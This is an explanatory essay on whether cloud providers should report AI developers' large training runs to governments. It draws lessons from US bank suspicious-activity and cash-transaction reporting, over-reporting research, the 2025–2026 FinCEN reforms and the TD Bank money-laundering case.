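# Making Cloud Providers Report on AI Developers: Evidence from Bank and Telecom Reporting Duties

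## Why governments make private firms report on their customers

Since 2023, researchers, lawmakers and some technology companies have debated whether cloud providers, which rent out computing power, should have to tell the government who is training powerful AI models on their machines. The idea draws on decades-old laws that require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious dealings, and telephone carriers to keep their networks ready for wiretaps. Banks, carriers and cloud providers are all intermediaries, meaning firms that stand between the state and the people it wants to oversee.

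Reporting duties are exceptions in American law, which mostly leaves people free to keep quiet about crimes they know of, as Hall (1996) explains in *An Emerging Duty to Report Criminal Conduct*. A federal statute dating from 1790 makes it an offence to conceal a felony, but courts have read it to punish active concealment, not silence alone. The exceptions have multiplied, but most fall on narrow groups whose work gives them knowledge that the police lack. Hall lists physicians who must report gunshot wounds, undertakers who must report suspicious deaths and, in Rhode Island, parking garage owners who must report bullet holes in cars. Often the group also holds a state licence, so it gets something in return for the burden. That argument suits banks well but cloud providers less so, since renting out chips in the United States doesn't require a charter.

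### Why overseers look at the cloud

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer produces such a model in a training run, a long computation that turns a very large amount of data into a working model. "Compute" means computing power, measured either as the number of arithmetic operations a run performs or as the capacity of the chips that perform them. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2024, according to figures in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024). By then, training an advanced model took tens of thousands of specialised chips.

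Heim and colleagues argue that this need for hardware gives governments a way to regulate AI that data and algorithms do not. So many chips in one place use too much electricity to go unnoticed. Because chips are physical objects, suppliers can withhold them from particular buyers, whereas an algorithm is much harder to keep from anyone. Regulators can also count chips and measure what they do. Few companies design the chips, make them or run the data centres that house them. The largest cloud providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and newer ones that specialise in AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

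Without reading its customers' data, a cloud provider also knows how many chips each customer uses, of what type and at what hours, and how much internet traffic passes in and out. Heim and colleagues point out that this information helps to tell training from everyday use. A cluster of chips that serves a finished model to the public exchanges traffic with the internet constantly, while a cluster that is training a model mostly reads data stored nearby. The provider cannot tell from this information what the new model will be able to do or what its developer wants it for.

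Monitoring only very large training runs would miss any dangerous model that took less compute to train. Better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute needed for any given ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Monitoring would also miss developers that own their data centres if only cloud providers had to report.

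### Access, identification and reporting

Public debate tends to confuse three separate duties. One is a duty to build access for the state. A telephone carrier under this duty installs a lawful interception system, the equipment authorities use to carry out authorised wiretaps. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) imposes this duty. The carrier keeps the equipment working and waits for a lawful request, without volunteering information about its customers.

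A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires an intermediary to establish and record who a customer is and who controls it. Control matters because a barred buyer can set up a shell company that is not itself barred. The record may stay on file for years before an official looks at it, if one ever does.

Under a reporting duty, the intermediary sends information to the government without waiting for a request. This is the most demanding of the three in that someone in government has to read what the intermediary sends.

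A government can impose any one of these duties without the others, and they can fail in different ways. Interception equipment gives permanent access to a network, which intruders may also find and use. Identity records are only as reliable as the documents they are based on, and reports can arrive faster than anyone can read them. Proposals for the cloud often combine several duties. For example, *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that compute providers secure systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules.

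Reporting duties also differ in what triggers a report. A threshold report is due whenever an objective quantity passes a set limit. A car dealer who takes more than 10,000 dollars in cash for a car has to report the sale, however respectable the buyer is. As Hall notes, most of the conduct in such reports is innocent. Governments collect them because large movements of cash are linked to crime often enough to make the reports useful, and because investigators can use computers to combine many routine reports and uncover a laundering scheme. The equivalent quantity for AI is the number of operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

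A suspicion report depends on the intermediary's judgment that something looks wrong. For example, a teacher who sees bruises on a pupil and suspects abuse at home must report it, though no statute sets a numerical threshold. American banks similarly file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives and stores bank reports. Hall stresses that this takes much more work than counting cash, because the bank has to watch its customers closely and then decide what is worth reporting.

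Threshold reports and suspicion reports have different weaknesses. A threshold is easy for firms to apply and for regulators to check, but people who know where it is can stay below it. Someone with 15,000 dollars in cash can make two deposits, and this is common enough that federal law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report. A developer could in principle divide a training run between two providers in the same way. Thresholds also go out of date as technology changes, which is why Heim and colleagues want regular reviews built into any compute rule. Suspicion reports can catch conduct for which no legislator thought to set a threshold. But nobody can say in advance exactly what an intermediary should find suspicious, even though it looks obvious after a scandal.

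### When a third party is worth enlisting

Legal scholars who study these duties usually start from Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman set four conditions for when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who might be able to prevent it, such as accountants with fraudulent clients and employers who hire workers without legal status.

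First, the penalties a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers must be too weak to deter them. A fine does little to deter someone who cannot pay it, and finding offenders is expensive. Second, private incentives must be missing or too weak. If a firm would turn the wrongdoer away anyway to protect its reputation, a legal duty adds only paperwork. Third, the third party must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or where else they might go. Finally, the law must be able to get the third party to do this at an acceptable cost.

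The condition about incentives has caused some confusion. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, condenses Kraakman's test to efficacy, cost and incentive, and takes the last to mean that a good gatekeeper already has some reason of its own to keep watch. An auditor, for example, loses clients if investors stop trusting its signature. The two readings are close, because the case for a legal duty is probably strongest when a firm has some reason to keep watch but not enough to do so without a law. Firms with ample reason don't need the law, while those with none need constant policing, which is expensive.

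Reliability is the hardest condition to meet when the misconduct is deliberate. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), Kraakman wrote that much then depends on how easily wrongdoers can bypass honest gatekeepers. A money launderer, for example, may need only one careless bank. A concentrated cloud market helps because a developer that the large providers refuse has few other places to rent tens of thousands of chips, though it could still look abroad or buy its own.

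This reasoning is harder to apply to reporting, because a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense prevents misconduct by withholding support. He contrasted gatekeepers with whistleblowers, and *The New Gatekeepers*, a *Virginia Law Review* article on large firms as enforcers, also uses that contrast. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer's chips is a gatekeeper, but one that files a report and keeps the chips running has not stopped anything. A pure reporting duty therefore meets the condition about stopping misconduct only if the provider notices the training run, an official reads the report, and somebody with legal authority acts on it in time.

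Huang shows that how hard an intermediary tries also depends on whether it must stop offenders or only report them. Suppose a government that catches half of all offenders and fines each of them 20,000 dollars switches to catching a tenth and fining each 100,000. The average penalty per offender is still 10,000 dollars, so in theory crime is no more attractive than before. But the intermediary's own lapses come to light mainly when the police catch an offender it let through, and that now happens a fifth as often. Huang argues that an intermediary with a duty to stop offenders will therefore take less care. One that only has to report them could take more care or less. It runs less risk of exposure, but each report now threatens an offender with a heavier penalty, which scares some offenders off and makes diligent reporting more worthwhile. This result is theoretical, and real banks may behave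 differently, but it is a reason for caution about applying lessons from auditors, who block transactions, to firms that only report them.

Some scholars doubt that policy makers can often justify gatekeeper liability. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that holding gatekeepers liable, in addition to the individuals and companies who do wrong, is justified only if it deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives would, which depends on many complex conditions. For AI, the obvious alternative is to require developers to disclose their own training runs, much as securities law requires companies to disclose their own affairs. A cloud provider's report is useful to the extent that it reveals what the developer's own disclosure would leave out, whether because the developer lied, stayed silent or is beyond the regulator's reach.

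*The New Gatekeepers* describes how US agencies have come to rely on very large companies to police other businesses, with Facebook monitoring the privacy practices of app developers and Exxon reviewing environmental standards on offshore oil platforms. This lets a regulator do much more with a small budget, but it also raises concerns about accountability, because private companies make decisions that courts rarely review and over which the public has little say.

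### Four outcomes to look for

Whether Kraakman's conditions hold in a particular industry is an empirical question, and the history of banks and telecom carriers provides some of the evidence. The outcomes that matter most for the cloud are compliance quality, over-reporting, security holes and market concentration.

Compliance quality means how well intermediaries do what the law requires, and whether their records and reports are accurate and useful. The best evidence comes from inspectors who compare reports with the underlying records, and from counts of how many reports investigators open, use and build cases on. Spending is poor evidence. Gadinis recounts in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* that J.P. Morgan hired 8,000 people in 2014 alone to improve its compliance with money-laundering law. That hiring is a good measure of what the duty cost the bank, but it is little evidence of whether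 laundering became harder. Fines are ambiguous because each one shows both that a firm failed and that the failure was detected.

An intermediary over-reports when it sends the government material of little or no use. The usual cause is defensive filing, which means reporting to avoid a penalty rather than because the conduct looks criminal. A bank that misses a launderer may pay a large fine, while a needless report has little consequence for the bank beyond the time spent writing it, so a cautious compliance officer files the report. Signs of over-reporting include a jump in filings after a well-publicised penalty, with no matching rise in crime, and a large share of reports that nobody ever uses. The presence of innocent customers in the files isn't enough to prove over-reporting, because threshold reports cover mostly innocent conduct by design. Threshold reports become excessive when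 the threshold is so low that the useful ones are lost among the rest.

A security hole here means a way in for intruders that exists because of the duty, such as interception equipment or a store of sensitive records. Heim and colleagues warn that each additional party with access to AI companies' commercial information raises the chance of a leak. The strongest evidence of one would be a documented break-in where the attackers used equipment or data that the company held only because the law required it. Other break-ins at companies under a duty are much weaker evidence, because the attackers might have got in anyway. A lack of known break-ins is only mildly reassuring, because skilled intruders try to stay hidden.

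A reporting duty can cause market concentration, a shift of business towards a few large firms, because much of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a compliance programme costs 5 million dollars a year. That is 0.005 percent of revenue for a hyperscaler with 100 billion dollars in revenue, and 5 percent for a neocloud with 100 million. The smaller firm may raise its prices, sell itself to a rival, or drop a whole class of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in, which is known as de-risking. Huang notes that de-risking by banks harms people who had no part in the decision, since losing access to banking can push customers into poverty. He adds that competing banks may each tighten their checks partly to drive launderers to their rivals, until all of them check more than is worthwhile.

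If a reporting duty concentrates an industry, closures and mergers should rise after it takes effect, and the largest firms should gain market share. These changes have to be compared with those among similar firms not subject to the duty, because industries also consolidate for other reasons. Concentration has some advantages for overseers, since five providers are easier to supervise than five hundred and a developer with something to hide has fewer places to go.

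## US bank suspicious activity reports and the problem of over-reporting

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 is the basis of nearly all bank reporting in the United States. It lets the Treasury require banks to keep records and report certain transactions. Under the best-known requirement, which the Treasury set in 1972, a bank files a currency transaction report (CTR) for a cash transaction of more than $10,000.

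Launderers soon began to split their deposits, a practice known as structuring or smurfing, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Much dirty money also never becomes cash. A 1992 statute therefore gave the Treasury power to require reports of suspicious transactions, and banks have filed SARs since 1996. Takáts (2006) points out in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that regulators left "suspicious" vague on purpose, because banks that only had to follow a precise rule would have no reason to keep learning how launderers operate.

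After the attacks of 11 September 2001, FinCEN extended the duty under that year's USA PATRIOT Act to securities and futures firms, casinos, insurers and money services businesses, such as firms that wire cash abroad, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Banks also started having to look for customers who finance terrorism. Unlike drug dealers, who move large sums from crime, these customers may move small sums from a salary or a charity. Takáts reports that the September 11 attackers transferred about $500,000 in all, while a single launderer for the Colombian cartels moved up to $550 million.

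### From the alert to the police search

If the owner of a small shop deposits 3,000 dollars in cash ten times in two weeks, none of the deposits needs a CTR, but the bank's software may well flag them. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting*, a chapter of the manual that federal bank examiners use, gives the example of a filter that picks out cash transactions of around 3,000 dollars when they add up to 30,000 over 15 days. More advanced systems compare each account with its own history or with similar customers' accounts. The software then raises an alert, which means only that someone should look at the activity.

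An analyst checks what the bank already knows about the shop, such as what it sells and how much cash it said it would handle, and may search the news for the owner's name. Many alerts have an innocent cause, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. If the deposits still make no sense, the analyst recommends a report and passes the file to a manager or committee for a decision.

A bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is linked to crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. It must report suspected crimes by insiders whatever the amount. The bank doesn't have to prove that a crime took place, because that is the police's job.

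A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report after it concludes that activity is suspicious, or 60 days if it cannot identify a suspect. The bank may reach that conclusion well after its software raised the alert. In an emergency, it must also telephone the police. The form has checkboxes for the type of activity and a written narrative, the only place where the bank explains what seemed wrong. If the activity continues, the bank can file again about every four months. It must keep its supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators without requiring a court order.

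The report goes into a database at FinCEN. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 agencies can use the database's search tool, and their staff made about 2.5 million searches that year. Some federal agencies have connected the data to their own systems, where they ran another 61 million searches. A detective investigating the shopkeeper for another reason might search the name and find the report years after the bank filed it. In some districts, teams of federal, state and local officers also read the latest local reports every month and pick out those that deserve investigation.

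### Secrecy, immunity and one-sided penalties

Federal law forbids a bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) on it. If a private litigant subpoenas a SAR, the bank must refuse and may not reveal whether one exists. The ban keeps suspects from learning of a report and fleeing or moving their money, but it also prevents innocent customers from correcting mistakes.

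The customer also cannot sue, because the law protects banks from civil liability for their reports, including voluntary reports on sums below the legal minimum. Without this protection, banks might hold back reports on rich or litigious customers. But it removes one of the few reasons for banks to be careful about whom they name. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

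Penalties also encourage over-reporting, because banks can be fined for failing to file a SAR but, as Takáts notes, not for reporting a lawful transaction. In the mid-2000s, failures to file cost Riggs Bank $25 million, Arab Bank $24 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million. Penalties have since grown, and in fiscal year 2025 FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had deliberately left much of its business unmonitored.

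Under the FFIEC manual, the decision to file is a subjective judgment, and examiners should not criticize a bank that followed a sound procedure and decided not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or there is evidence of bad faith. But the bankers GAO interviewed for its 2009 study said they filed some reports they thought unnecessary because they expected examiners to question any decision not to file.

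FinCEN's director at the time, William Fox, had already devoted a speech to such defensive filing (*Remarks of William J. Fox*, 2004). Fox told an audience of bankers and lawyers that "we all know this phenomenon is occurring", often on the advice of the banks' lawyers. He thought the banks' fear of looking soft on terrorism was justified. He was worried by a recent case in Mississippi, where federal prosecutors had obtained $40 million from a bank over missing and inaccurate SARs, and by stories of examiners who judged a bank by how many SARs similar banks had filed. Fox said that needless reports, though cheap to store, lowered the value of all the others and put innocent people's affairs into a government computer.

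### Takáts's model

Takáts turned this complaint into a mathematical model in which a bank handles a transaction that may or may not be money laundering. The bank can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it a high or low signal that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to report. The government sees only whether the bank reported, chooses how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it prosecutes a transaction the bank did not report.

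Let q be the chance that the transaction is criminal, given what the bank has seen. Let I be the chance that the government uncovers the truth about an unreported transaction, F the fine, and c the cost of a report. The bank reports when the expected fine for silence exceeds the cost of reporting:

q × I × F > c

Dividing both sides by I × F shows how suspicious a transaction has to be before the bank reports it:

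q > c / (I × F)

Doubling the fine halves this cutoff. The same happens if the government becomes twice as good at uncovering unreported crimes, or if software makes reports half as expensive.

When fines are very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring at all, so it has nothing to report. When fines are moderate, it monitors and reports only the transactions with a high signal, which is what the government wants. When fines are too high, it reports every transaction. The government then can't use the reports to decide which transactions to investigate, so it prosecutes no more laundering than it did when fines were very low. Society is worse off than with very low fines, because banks now spend money on monitoring and paperwork. Takáts calls this rise and fall in prosecutions the "information Laffer curve", after the economists' curve that shows tax revenue falling once tax rates get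 too high.

In some conditions no fine works. The fine has to be large enough to make monitoring worthwhile, and small enough that the bank doesn't report everything it monitors. Takáts shows that such a fine exists only if

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of monitoring a transaction, α is the share of transactions that are criminal, and δ is the chance that the signal is right. Suppose one transaction in a hundred is criminal. If the signal is right 90 percent of the time, monitoring a transaction can cost up to about eight times as much as filing a report. If it is right only 60 percent of the time, monitoring can cost no more than about half as much as a report. So fines are least able to produce useful reports when intermediaries have poor means of telling good customers from bad.

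Takáts argues from the model that the fine should go down when a crime comes to seem more harmful, because the government then investigates harder, which already puts more pressure on banks. Lawmakers usually raise penalties in that case, as they did after 2001. Takáts also proposes a period free of fines for banks with good reporting records and a fee for every report. The government could return the money from the fee to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to make each bank consider whether a report is worth filing.

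Takáts's argument depends heavily on the assumption that a bank cannot convey how suspicious it is. Actual SARs include a narrative, and a good one can show whether a case is serious or the filing is precautionary. The assumption is most realistic when narratives are vague or nobody has time to read them. Regulators also fine banks for poor monitoring systems, not just for individual missed reports, though Takáts replies that they test a system by what it missed.

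### An illustration

The numbers below are invented. Suppose that a report costs 200 dollars, and that the government eventually discovers every crime a bank fails to report. A bank has three groups of transactions:

| Transactions | Chance that each is criminal | Criminal transactions expected | Expected fine for not reporting one, if the fine is 5,000 dollars | The same, if the fine is 50,000 dollars |
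|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 2,500 dollars | 25,000 dollars |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 250 dollars | 2,500 dollars |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 25 dollars | 250 dollars |

With a fine of 5,000 dollars, the bank reports any transaction with more than a 4 percent chance of being criminal. It files 1,100 reports, covering the top two groups, and 100 of them concern real crimes. With a fine of 50,000 dollars, the cutoff falls to 0.4 percent and the bank reports all 11,100 transactions, of which 150 are criminal.

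The larger fine leads banks to report 50 more crimes. But suppose investigators have time to open only 1,100 reports and cannot tell which are the most promising. Under the smaller fine they open every report and find all 100 crimes, while under the larger one they open about a tenth of the reports and find about 15.

If the investigators could rank the reports perfectly, they would open the same 1,100 files as before and still find 100. The extra reports would then not harm investigations, but they would cost the bank 2 million dollars and add 10,000 names to the database. If each transaction belongs to a different customer, 9,950 of those people would be innocent. So the damage from over-reporting depends mainly on how well the recipient can sort and search the reports.

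The government probably doesn't discover every crime that banks fail to report. If it discovered one in ten, fines would have to be ten times as large to have the same effect as if it discovered them all. This is one reason the huge penalties in the news don't prove that banks face too much pressure to report.

### Filings and prosecutions

Takáts tested the model against American data from about 1996 to 2004. The penalties that FinCEN itself imposed for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Filings by banks and other deposit-takers grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Estimates of the amount of money laundering hardly changed, but federal prosecutions with laundering as the most serious charge peaked in 1999 and then declined.

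The model predicts this pattern, but other explanations also fit it. Prosecutors' priorities may have changed after September 2001, and a count of laundering cases leaves out SARs that led to fraud convictions. The decline also began before FinCEN imposed its first such fines in 2002, although other penalties had been rising since the mid-1990s. Takáts had no comparison group of similar banks whose fines stayed constant. He describes the evidence as scattered and offers his proposals as suggestions for debate.

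Deposit-taking institutions filed about 163,000 SARs in 2000 and 649,000 in 2007. When GAO examined why filings grew, regulators, police and bankers most often gave two reasons: automated systems had begun to flag far more unusual activity than employees could spot by hand, and a few large public penalties in 2004 and 2005 had led other banks to examine their customers more closely. The largest institutions' filings grew fastest between 2004 and 2005, which fits the second explanation.

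That jump may reflect defensive filing, but a successful deterrent would also produce it. A bank that ignored its duties until it saw a rival pay 40 million dollars might start filing reports it should have filed all along. Regulators and some police officials told GAO that they could not determine how much of the growth was defensive. This gap in the evidence remains serious, and closing it would require independent reviewers to compare a sample of reports with the underlying accounts.

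Filings have kept rising since then. FinCEN's totals for recent fiscal years, which end in September, are:

| Fiscal year | SARs | CTRs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4.3 million | 20.6 million |
| 2023 | 4.6 million | 20.9 million |
| 2024 | 4.7 million | 20.5 million |
| 2025 | 4.8 million | 21.5 million |

FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* (web edition) attributes 2.8 million of the 2025 SARs to banks and other deposit-takers, about 17 times as many as they filed in 2000. Money services businesses filed another 1.26 million. About 1.25 million SARs, roughly a quarter of the total, mentioned structuring, meaning that they concerned people who seemed to be avoiding the cash-reporting threshold.

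### What investigators do with the reports

For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group that lobbies for large banks, collected data from 19 institutions. They reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Banks like to quote the report's finding that, among the institutions that kept track, a median of 4 percent of SARs led to a follow-up from law enforcement.

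The institute has an interest in a low number because its members pay for the system and want lighter rules. The sample was also small, and large banks may file differently from small ones. More fundamentally, a bank only learns that the police have used a report if they contact the bank. A detective who finds an address in the database, or rules out a suspect, has no need to call. The 4 percent is therefore better read as a minimum for how often the police use reports. It does show that banks get little feedback on their reports, which makes it hard for them to improve.

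Investigators reply that reports gain value when they can be searched together. A SAR about a shopkeeper's deposits may look trivial until two other banks report the same phone number. Federal officials told GAO that SARs could prove useful months or years after filing, once investigators had learned more about a suspect's associates. In a later survey, *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), GAO estimated that 72 percent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

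Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards in fiscal year 2025, and investigators in those cases had reviewed 16,172 bank reports, more than 400 per case. Agencies naturally nominate their best work, so the average case must use far fewer. But cases like these would be hard to build if banks reported only what looked serious at the time.

The GAO survey is consistent with the banks' 4 percent figure, because most investigators can use SARs even if most SARs never help any investigator. In fiscal year 2025, subjects of FBI investigations in five major programmes, including terrorism, public corruption and complex financial crime, appeared in about 20,000 SARs. This equals around 0.4 percent of the number filed that year, though the FBI is only one of hundreds of agencies with access.

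The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) searched the database in 94 percent of their cases in 2025, and about 89 percent of the cases they opened had a main subject who appeared in a bank report. The second figure doesn't show that the reports led to the cases, because an investigation can also lead to a report. According to the FFIEC manual, a subpoena for a customer's records should prompt a bank to review the account, and that review may lead to a SAR.

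A better measure is the share of investigations that began with a report, which for the IRS was 11.7 percent. Of these, 89 percent began with a SAR and 9 percent with a CTR. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank and long-standing critic of the Act, says the share has fallen for four years in a row and takes its low level as a sign that the reports are losing value. The share leaves out reports that helped with a case already open. Still, it suggests that bank reports usually help investigators pursue people they have already heard of.

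User surveys are less informative. In a FinCEN survey, 91 percent of respondents considered the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. But the roughly 1,400 respondents were all users of the search tool, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the usefulness of the results.

Keeping a large store of reports also creates a security risk. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 SARs that a FinCEN official had leaked to a reporter. More recently, FedScoop reported that the Treasury's inspector general had found that FinCEN did not comply with several data-protection requirements for the database, including in its agreements with agencies that use it. Defensive filing makes any leak worse because the leak then exposes many people whom no bank seriously suspected.

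### Cash reports and a threshold from 1972

Banks and other firms file more than four times as many CTRs as SARs, even though a CTR only requires a bank to count cash, which gives it no reason to file out of caution.

The number of currency transaction reports is high mainly because the Treasury has never adjusted the reporting threshold for inflation. About 167 million were filed between fiscal years 2014 and 2023, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), and the annual number has risen by about 62 percent since 2002. The threshold was set at 10,000 dollars in 1972, which is equivalent to about 72,880 dollars in 2023. GAO calculates that adjusting it for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014.

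Investigators open only a small share of these reports. GAO lists unused currency transaction reports (CTRs) among the system's inefficiencies. According to the IRS, its criminal investigators made about 2.2 million searches a year against suspicious activity reports (SARs) between 2023 and 2025, and about 870,000 a year against CTRs. According to FinCEN, only about one in a hundred IRS investigations began with a CTR.

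Cash reports still have value. In two-thirds of the investigations that the IRS opened in 2025, the main subject appeared in a currency transaction report (CTR), which can show an investigator where someone banks and how much cash they handle. The reporting threshold also forces launderers to make many small deposits, which take more effort and are suspicious. GAO judged that changes could reduce the burden on banks and still give the police useful information.

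Thresholds can also vary by location. To find cartel money, FinCEN requires money services businesses in parts of the south-west border region to report cash transactions between 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), when FinCEN renewed the order in September 2026, it dropped California and Arizona and replaced whole counties in Texas and New Mexico with particular postal codes. This gives investigators more detail where they expect to need it, without requiring more reports from the whole country.

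### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Since late 2025 the Treasury has been trying to get banks to spend less time on reports of little value. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators issued *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that a bank need not file a SAR merely because a transaction is close to $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer is breaking the law. Many SARs mention structuring, so this could in principle remove a lot of them.

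Under the guidance, banks also don't have to conduct separate reviews of customers they have already reported or document each decision not to file. The second point matters because if a bank has to document its reasons for not filing, that takes time too, and filing becomes the easier choice. In Takáts's terms, reducing the work of not filing has the same effect as a small fee on reports. But the guidance only clarified existing law, and a bank that misses a money launderer can still face a penalty.

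In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that addresses penalties. Once a bank had properly set up its compliance programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running the programme, and they would have to consult FinCEN first (FinCEN 2026, summary of the proposal). FinCEN also accepts in the proposal that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. The rule is close to what Takáts recommended twenty years earlier, because it would lower the expected fine for an honest mistake but not for neglect. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal for the banks it supervises in July, and both were still proposals in late October.

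The proposed rule does not change the SAR and CTR requirements, as the consultancy K2 Integrity points out. In September 2026, however, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that the department was considering higher thresholds for both reports and might take account of how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). A higher dollar minimum for SARs would reduce the number of reports on small sums, but criminals would also know how much they could move without triggering one.

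Also in September, regulators reminded banks that the ban on disclosing a SAR does not stop them from discussing the underlying transactions. A bank may ask a customer where money came from, or explain that it closed an account because of suspected fraud. If banks ask such questions, they will find ordinary explanations for some puzzling deposits before filing a report.

It is too early to tell whether banks are filing less. Fiscal year 2025 ended nine days before FinCEN issued the guidance, so that year's total of 4.8 million SARs cannot reflect its effect. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a separate count of 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024, but less than three months of that year came after the guidance. Banks may also wait to see how examiners behave before changing their habits. FinCEN still punishes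 serious failures heavily. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty ever against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

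## TD Bank and the incentive to look away

TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion Bank and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left most of its transactions unexamined in the years when many other banks were filing reports out of caution. On 10 October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an inadequate compliance programme, file inaccurate cash reports and launder money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* It was the largest bank ever to plead guilty to violating the Bank Secrecy Act and the first US bank to admit to a money-laundering conspiracy, Fortune (2024) reported.

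The penalties came to about $3.1 billion. The Justice Department imposed $1.89 billion, FinCEN $1.3 billion, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, $450 million, and the Federal Reserve $123.5 million. These add up to more than $3.1 billion because the agencies credited some payments against each other's penalties.

Much of what the public knows about the case comes from FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD admitted the facts set out in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's other findings.

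### Trillions of dollars outside the software

Monitoring software can only flag transactions that a bank feeds into it. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD left 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, out of this monitoring, according to a Justice Department announcement that the IRS reposted as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). The software could not read 98 percent of domestic ACH transfers, which are electronic transfers between banks used for wages, bills and apps such as Venmo, and it missed nearly all cheques.

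Most of this money was surely legitimate, and branch staff could still refer odd behaviour to investigators by hand. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that TD failed to report properly, which equals less than 0.01% of the unmonitored sum. But nobody knows how much more an adequate monitoring system would have found.

TD's compliance staff had known about the ACH gap since at least 2012, when a senior manager rejected a proposal to close it. Between 2017 and 2021 staff proposed six new monitoring rules, and the bank implemented none of them.

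The reason was money. Executives followed what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which was meant to keep compliance spending level. Spending stayed level from 2017 to 2019 while the bank's assets grew, and FinCEN found that TD knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers. The bank's US and global heads of compliance each listed working within the flat budget as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments. In 2021 compliance managers wrote that developing a new rule was "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required.

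Most of the cost of a rule comes from the alerts it produces, because an analyst has to review each one. In 2018, TD's auditors found that the bank's rules left out some countries it considered high-risk. Managers then approved only changes that would not produce more false alarms, so staff could remove countries from the rules but not add any. A later review found that adding every high-risk country to the cash machine rules would raise monthly alerts by more than 250 percent.

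Some of TD's monitoring rules were poorly suited to the products they covered. TD monitored payments through Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with a rule designed for wire transfers. The rule raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days. Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a single sender could trigger the alert only by sending the full 30-day limit within five business days.

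Even this limited monitoring produced more work than the staff could handle. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review, and FinCEN found that TD filed over 6,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs) late during its backlogs. The bank was also slow to close accounts it had judged too risky to keep. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whose accounts were awaiting closure received more than $5 billion.

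### What employees noticed

The largest laundering network in FinCEN's account belonged to Da Ying Sze, who moved more than $400 million through TD. Sze's network took cash to about 100 branches, used it to buy official bank cheques and wired money abroad. Sze also gave bank employees at least $57,000 in gift cards in 2020 and 2021. According to ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that helped publish the leaked SARs in 2020, prosecutors said a network laundered over $470 million in drug cash with the help of bribed employees.

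A currency transaction report (CTR) must name the person who brings in the cash. Tellers knew Sze, but more than 500 of TD's CTRs, covering over $400 million, did not accurately identify the people involved. At least once, an employee accepted a photo of someone else's ID on Sze's phone. The false reports sent investigators after the wrong people, which shows that even a report triggered by a fixed threshold depends on the clerk to fill it in honestly.

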